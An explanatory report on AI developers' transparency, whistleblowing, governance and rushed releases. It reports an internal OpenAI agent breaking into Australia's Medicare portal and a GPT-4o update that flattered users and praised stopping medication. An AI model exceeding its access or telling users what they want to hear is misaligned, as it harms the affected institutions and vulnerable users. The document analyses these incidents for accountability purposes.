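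According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, only a short model card that safety experts criticised. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to check.

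### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees are often the only people who could tell outsiders that a published safety report leaves something out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Piper, reprinted in Willison, 2024). For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

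Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said he signed only to avoid losing his equity, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety there, refused to sign and gave up his equity.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the provision should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed by it, adding "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

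Vox then published company documents that made both explanations harder to accept. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) described documents with Altman's signature from April 2023. In a passage that Hasnain quotes, Vox reported that Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature means that he approved the terms, but he may not have known what they said, because chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause.

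On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The ban on mentioning the agreement may have done more damage than the ban on criticism. Outsiders didn't know that former staff had promised to keep quiet, so a former employee who said nothing about safety could seem to have no complaints.

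In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
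- promise not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed

Their main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to be first. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

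The letter described no incident in which OpenAI had hidden a danger. The signatories may have known of none, or they may still have been bound by confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had not withdrawn. The letter is good evidence that staff felt unable to speak, but because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, it is weak evidence about what they would have said.

### The Medicare portal

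The evidence about what happened inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is much better, because the Australian parliament published almost 100 pages of the government's emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct how an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got into a Medicare data portal. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system.

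Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

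| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia was checking the email |

OpenAI's secrecy therefore accounts for about a third of the 88 days between the breach and its confirmation. The longest delay came from poor monitoring. In the earlier inequality, both delays lengthen *d*, the time to detect a fault, because Services Australia could not repair a weakness it didn't know about. Anyone else who found the weakness in those weeks could also have used it.

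Kwon, who had taken the blame for the exit agreements two years earlier, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had apologised publicly the week before.

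Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

That last admission supports the critics, because it means OpenAI could have said nothing and probably got away with it. But OpenAI did send the email, and it offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, which counts in its favour. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no such breaches of Australian government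 websites, but this is reassuring only if it has searched as thoroughly, since a company that never searched would have nothing to report.

Australian officials were also slow. News of the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, where staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government has since set up a task force, considered whether the agent's actions broke Australian law, and planned an AI safety law for 2027. It is also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

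The case also makes public counts of AI accidents look less reliable, because they can't include a breach that only the developer knows about. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security.

### When is secrecy justified?

Companies usually defend secrecy by pointing to trade secrets, the security of their models, or the danger of helping attackers.

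Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to disclose how a model is trained. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a better method doesn't have to explain it to competitors. But competitors can rarely learn how to build anything from the results of a safety test, and a regulator could read the more sensitive details in confidence. Copyright lawsuits over training data also give companies a less respectable motive for hiding it.

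Security justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. Eight of the 13 developers in the index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues note that these included Anthropic and Google, even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Developers have a strong reason to hide some details of safety tests, because those details could help attackers. A developer that checks whether a model can help make a biological weapon should not publish the model's best answers. It can still publish the result, the date of the test and the name of whoever ran it.

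The same reason for secrecy applies to incidents, but only temporarily and only towards the public. Security researchers who find a weakness in somebody else's system normally tell the owner and wait for a fix before announcing it. OpenAI would have been right to keep the Medicare weakness out of the newspapers in August, but keeping it from Services Australia could only have helped an attacker.

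None of the three reasons justifies the exit agreements. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects trade secrets and security. A ban on criticism adds protection only against opinions and embarrassing facts, which a board or regulator may need to hear.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on each new model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework setting out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Companies may remove trade secrets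 and security details if they explain in general terms what they have left out.

Google could not easily repeat the Gemini delay under this law. The law exempts models shared mainly so that others can evaluate them, so Google might argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count, but that would be hard to defend for a chatbot open to everyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

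SB 53 would have done less in the Medicare case. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe, though the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that takes health statistics from a government website probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would only have to tell California, not the victim.

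New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on safety frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. This law too is aimed at catastrophic harm, but a 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare breach would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can investigate it, and can't use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These rules meet part of what the "right to warn" signatories asked for. However, the law protects only employees whose job is to deal with these risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a falsified test may not be covered, and nobody gets protection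 for talking to a journalist. New York relies on its general whistleblower law instead of adding new rules for AI.

### Would a silent company be safer?

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He and his partners said their first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that they would sell nothing before it. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product.

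A serious argument for this arrangement is that a company with no customers loses no sales by testing for another month, so it has much less reason to hurry than Anthropic or OpenAI. It also has no launch to exaggerate. In the racing model, a race is less dangerous when teams don't know how capable their competitors are, and a company that publishes nothing gives its competitors no results to try to match. Unlike Holmes in her stealth years, Sutskever has not claimed to have a working product, so his company's silence isn't hiding a false claim.

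But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also unreleased, and it reached a foreign government's website while OpenAI was only evaluating it. A company that releases nothing can still hurt people if its model does damage during testing, and fewer outsiders will be able to notice. Such a company also has no users to find the faults its own tests miss. Sutskever has moved some way towards this view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and letting the public see it in advance.

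The new laws are also weakest for a company like this. California requires a report on a new model only at release, and a company without revenue falls below the $500 million threshold for publishing a safety framework. If it trained a large enough model, it would still have to report critical incidents and follow whistleblower rules, but the state would learn about its safety almost entirely from the company itself or from an employee willing to speak.

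## What does the 2023 firing of Sam Altman show about character and safety?

Several people who had worked with Altman testified about his conduct in April and May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. Much of their testimony was about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. The board had to take him back within days. A smaller part of the testimony, and the most important for safety, was about decisions to release models.

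### How the board fired Altman and lost

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that investors had funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. The investors had no votes to overrule the board.

The complaints about Altman came from his own senior staff. Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for more than a year, CNA reported. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied much of the material, including screenshots and records of text messages. Sutskever put it all into a 52-page memo to the board, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of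 lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman rejected such descriptions in court, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and another director, said the firing had no single cause. She described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to remove him.

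| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive |
| 17 November | The board announces that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" |
| 19 November | The board stands by its decision and picks Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati |
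| 20 November | Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff is open, and more than 750 of them threaten to accept it |
| 21 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return, with a mostly new board |

Murati was the first to sign the staff letter. Sutskever signed it too, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

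OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI didn't publish the full findings, and the new directors who oversaw the review had their seats because the old board had lost the dispute. Still, Shear, whom the old board had chosen, wrote when he took the job that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner also dismissed the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024).

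That fits poorly with the story that cautious directors stopped a reckless founder from launching something dangerous. But the directors' reasons were partly connected to safety. Murati texted Altman that weekend that they did not want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the chief executive, so they can't judge whether it is safe if they can't believe him.

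### Why did the staff want him back?

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company had signed the letter supporting Altman. This deserves some weight, since many of the signatories had worked with him for years. They told the board that the way it removed him had damaged both the company and its mission.

OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake. That autumn the company was arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The firing put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after Altman returned.

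An employee might have shares worth $3 million at the planned price and think that if Altman stays out, there is a 70 percent chance that OpenAI falls apart and her shares become worthless. The expected value of her shares would then be $900,000, so the board's decision would have an expected cost to her of $2.1 million. This gives her a reason to want Altman back whether or not she thinks he is honest.

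Employees who threaten to resign normally risk ending up without a job. Microsoft's job offer removed most of that risk, and each signature made it less attractive to be among the few who stayed behind. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted the company to survive with Altman in charge, but its more than 750 signatures can't be counted as independent judgments of his honesty.

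Most of the signatories also knew little about the board's reasons. The board gave no examples in its public statement, and Murati, who could have given many, kept quiet about her part in the firing. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Murati also complained that the directors had not justified their decision well enough. She testified that she pressed them for a fuller explanation and wanted Altman to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

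Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and neither retracted it in court in 2026. They had supported his return because they thought the company might not survive otherwise, which they considered worse than bringing back a chief executive they had criticised at length.

### The dispute over the deployment safety board

Most of Murati's testimony was about how Altman treated his executives, but one incident involved a safety decision. OpenAI has a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews a model's risks before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need the safety board's review. Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026) that she answered "No" when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

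She had checked with Jason Kwon, a lawyer at OpenAI, and testified that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a different version. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on non-profits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question and had not witnessed the events, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI released the model without a review. If Molo meant the incident that Murati described, as seems likely, her sworn account contradicts the most serious of the assumptions he gave Schizer.

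Altman may have said something untrue without lying. He could have misunderstood Kwon, or spoken to him before he had finished thinking about the question, and Murati herself used the mild word "misalignment" for the difference between Altman's and Kwon's accounts. But she had other complaints about Altman, and a mistake is harder to believe in when it is not the only one. When lawyers asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

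How much safety OpenAI would have lost by skipping the review depends on *q*, the share of the harm that testing would prevent in the earlier inequality. In 2023 *q* may have been low. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A slapdash review might have missed a serious fault.

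The bigger concern is that a false report may go unchecked. Suppose an executive wrongly reports that a model is exempt from review once in every ten releases, and a colleague checks half of these reports. One release in 20 would then go out unreviewed, without the reviewers knowing they had missed it. At OpenAI, the safeguard worked because Murati, who left the company in 2024, checked what Altman told her.

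### GPT-4 in India and the launch of ChatGPT

In another case, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to testimony from Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. TechCrunch reported her testimony in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Some accounts of the trial confuse this deployment with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

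Campbell objected to the precedent set in India, though she did not think the model there was a huge risk. She thought OpenAI needed to know that people were following its safety procedures before its models became more powerful. According to TechCrunch, the incident was also one of the old board's red flags.

The India launch fits the theory about money better than the theory about character. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released the model to users and had its own product to improve. A review board inside OpenAI offers limited protection if a partner can release a model before the board reviews it. Altman may still have been at fault for failing to prevent the launch or tell the directors about it, but replacing him would not have changed what Microsoft wanted.

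The directors had also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that they learned about it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without communicating with the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner, who had no such connection, had described the same thing two years before the trial.

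It is less clear whether this was a safety failure. ChatGPT used a model similar to ones OpenAI was already selling to software developers, and few people expected it to become so popular, so a chief executive could reasonably have regarded it as a minor launch. But it became one of the most important product releases in the history of AI, which is a good reason to tell the board even about launches that seem minor.

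### Murati's memo on doing everything fast

Two months before ChatGPT came out, Murati gave Altman a written list of criticisms that only he could read. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos. She said she and her colleagues talked about focus, but their real approach was "do-everything and do it fast", which she blamed on constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects.

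She also said the goal people at OpenAI cited most was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that it "didn't matter how we ...". This is the closest the trial evidence comes to the critics' picture of a founder pursuing money at speed. The memo is more reliable than most testimony because Murati wrote it for Altman, long before the lawsuit and before she had a competing company.

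But she complained that haste made OpenAI badly run, not that it had made any model dangerous. She told the court that her concerns were "completely management related". Some of her advice would have helped the company ship products sooner, since staff who keep switching projects finish fewer of them. A disorganised company may well make more safety mistakes, but the memo contains no example of one.

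### Altman's defence and Musk's interests

Some witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars in companies that did business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who joined the board after Altman's return and now chairs it, said Altman had been forthright about these conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict.

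Achiam's evidence is compatible with that of Murati, who complained that Altman told different people different things. Someone who always heard the truth from him would have had no reason to notice this. Taylor can speak only about the period after the firing, when Altman may have become more careful with his directors.

Altman was less convincing when Molo cross-examined him. He repeatedly said he had not seen his former colleagues' testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of offering "character assassination" instead of evidence.

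By Molo's count, eight witnesses, including Musk, had said that Altman misled or lied to people, but their accounts overlap. Sutskever drew on Murati's material for his memo, and Toner testified that what he and Murati told the board had materially advanced the board's own concerns. The directors also had some experiences of their own. Toner claimed that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's.

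Some of Altman's critics now compete with him. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei runs the company that competes most directly with OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that in April 2026 The New Yorker covered memos by Sutskever and Amodei, which its reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The three critics' interests are a reason for caution about what they say today. Those interests matter less for what Murati and Sutskever wrote while they still worked at OpenAI, because they stood to lose if the company did badly.

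Musk had the most obvious interest, since he owned a competing AI company and was asking the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. He claimed to be defending safety, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake and suggested that control might pass to his children when he died. Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by 2023, also remembered Musk's push for control as aggressive.

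Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called as a witness, admitted under questioning that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, although she called this opinion speculative. Her answer makes it hard to see the lawsuit as a contest between a careful founder and a careless one, though it doesn't make her criticisms of OpenAI any less accurate.

### What the court decided

The jury in Musk's lawsuit never decided whether Altman was honest. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations, so they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding.

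The relevant deadlines depended on whether Musk's alleged injuries dated from before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). All three dates are more than a year before the board fired Altman. The jurors could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed Murati's testimony. Gonzalez Rogers had also told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Nobody had to call every witness who knew about a particular release, so the evidence on safety has gaps.

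Musk called the outcome a licence to loot charities and promised to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. He could not appeal immediately because his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law were still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would have let him appeal at once. As of August she had not ruled on the request and he had not appealed. She had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The appeal that reached a higher court that summer came from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

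### How much depended on Altman?

The testimony supports the claim that one person's conduct can affect a safety decision. If Murati's account is right, a model nearly missed its review because of something Altman said, and no investor or competitor was involved. Someone more careful about facts might have asked the lawyers again before speaking, even under the same commercial pressure.

The witnesses gave much stronger evidence that directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them than that his conduct made OpenAI's products more dangerous. According to Murati, the model got its review. Microsoft carried out the launch in India, and even Campbell thought it posed no huge risk.

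Money had more influence on what happened after the firing. The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, offered them jobs if the directors refused to reinstate him. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had to believe he was honest to support his return. Another chief executive with the same share sale and investor might also have survived, as long as the staff thought the company would collapse without him.

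Toner and McCauley came to a similar view. They had fired Altman over his conduct, but in a 2024 article in The Economist they also blamed the system he worked in, arguing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, removing one person would not have been enough.

The result also complicates the comparison with Theranos, where Holmes and Balwani dismissed their laboratory staff's warnings and the people with the power to stop them didn't find out for years. At OpenAI, the board heard the warnings, believed them and fired Altman, but he still returned as CEO. How long it takes to deal with a problem therefore depends both on whether directors learn about it and on whether they have enough support from staff and investors to make their decision last.

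### What if the board's decision had stood?

If nobody could have forced the directors to resign, and everything else had been the same, Altman would probably have gone to Microsoft. Most of the staff had threatened to follow him, and Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and could supply the computing power. Within months, the same people might have been building much the same models for the same chief executive, but inside a public company whose directors answer to shareholders. The non-profit board would have kept its authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had few staff left. For anyone worried about Altman's character, this might have been worse than what happened.

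If the staff had been less able to leave, for example because Microsoft had made no offer, Shear or a permanent successor would have run a damaged but working company that might have kept more of its safety staff. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team and the one working on how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led the second team, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

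But a successor would still have needed Microsoft's computing power and faced the same competition from Google and Anthropic. That person might well have been more open with the board, but it is less likely that the company would have released its models much later.

Before November 2023, OpenAI's directors appeared to have the power to remove Altman for good. Everyone knew they could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody had yet seen a staff revolt reverse such a decision. By the directors' own account, he kept them poorly informed anyway. This makes it harder to argue that he might have behaved differently under directors he could not defeat, and so never been fired. That possibility is the most attractive one for people who think good rules can make up for a founder's faults.

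A threat of dismissal works only if directors can find out when they have been misled. Toner said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and for years the directors had no good way to test it. Murati checked his statement about the legal department by asking the lawyer concerned. If the deployment safety board had reported every release and every claimed exemption directly to the directors, they could have checked Altman's statements too, without waiting for a 52-page memo.

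## Have AI companies released products before the safety work was done?

Murati made sure that one OpenAI model got its safety review. The GPT-4 launch in India went ahead without one but did no known harm. Other releases have caused harm or led to lawsuits alleging it, and the best documented of these involved a car.

### Uber's self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had examined, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated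 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the clearest official finding that a company's culture contributed to a death involving AI.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

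Several other safeguards could still have helped her.

| Safeguard | What had happened to it |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Uber had programmed it to wait one second, then brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely |
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Uber switched it off during tests because the two radar systems might interfere with each other |
| A second person in the car | Uber had dropped this role in autumn 2017 |
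| The remaining operator | She was streaming a television show on her phone |
| Supervisors' checks of the in-car video | Supervisors rarely made them, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator |

Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the crash, it removed the wait and allowed the braking force to build up faster. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that with these two changes the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39. She would have had a much better chance of surviving at the lower speed.

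Uber knew about some of these dangers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for this. But the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there unless it first recognised the person and tracked them consistently. In the year before the crash, managers reviewing in-car videos had also caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the cars were routinely in accidents.

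The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records did not support this. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

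The report does not name an executive who chose to accept these risks. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations also handled safety. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car was an "operational decision" that let it run more test vehicles. This suggests Uber wanted to move quickly, but its co-founder Travis Kalanick had resigned as chief executive in June 2017, before the company switched to one operator per car. His character could have mattered only through habits the company kept after he resigned, and the NTSB did not investigate that.

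Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the company regretted the death and promised to "further prioritize safety". Uber also settled with the family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. When tests resumed nine months later, each car carried two operators and drove no faster than 25 mph. Engineers had also solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, so Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. None of these fixes required a scientific breakthrough, and Uber could have used a second operator and the lower speed limit from the start.

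### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had fitted the model's checks for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people familiar with the matter. All three said that safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders.

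A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was long enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem in April and arranged a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the group reviewing the results that it would have little time. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future.

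The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI act on bad results without delaying the release. But it would have helped only with a danger that the tests could find in a week and that the earlier version did not share. Nobody has shown that the model had any of the catastrophic abilities OpenAI was looking for, and the employees who complained expected it to pass. They objected that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

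GPT-4o's voice feature, which OpenAI held back, improved with more time. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published 87 days after the launch, says more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June, mostly on voice. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice 83 percent of the time, and the version OpenAI deployed did so 98 percent of the time. Correct answers to questions about a speaker's personal traits rose from 60 to 84 percent. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show that OpenAI rushed the text model's tests while taking more care over voice in the same few months.

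### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. That weekend, users posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each seemed helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's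 behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. It followed the user data and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Average approval can hide a serious problem. Suppose a new version of a model raises approval from 70 to 75 percent among 990 of 1,000 users, who are asking about ordinary things. The other ten are in a crisis, and their approval falls from 70 percent to zero. Overall approval still rises, to about 74 percent. In practice, the ratings may not show even that drop, because a person in a crisis may give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them.

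OpenAI had reason to expect this. Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* notes that Anthropic researchers had found that users prefer sycophancy. It also quotes an OpenAI study, published a month before the update, which warned that an emotionally engaging chatbot might manipulate users' needs "in ways that undermine longer-term well-being".

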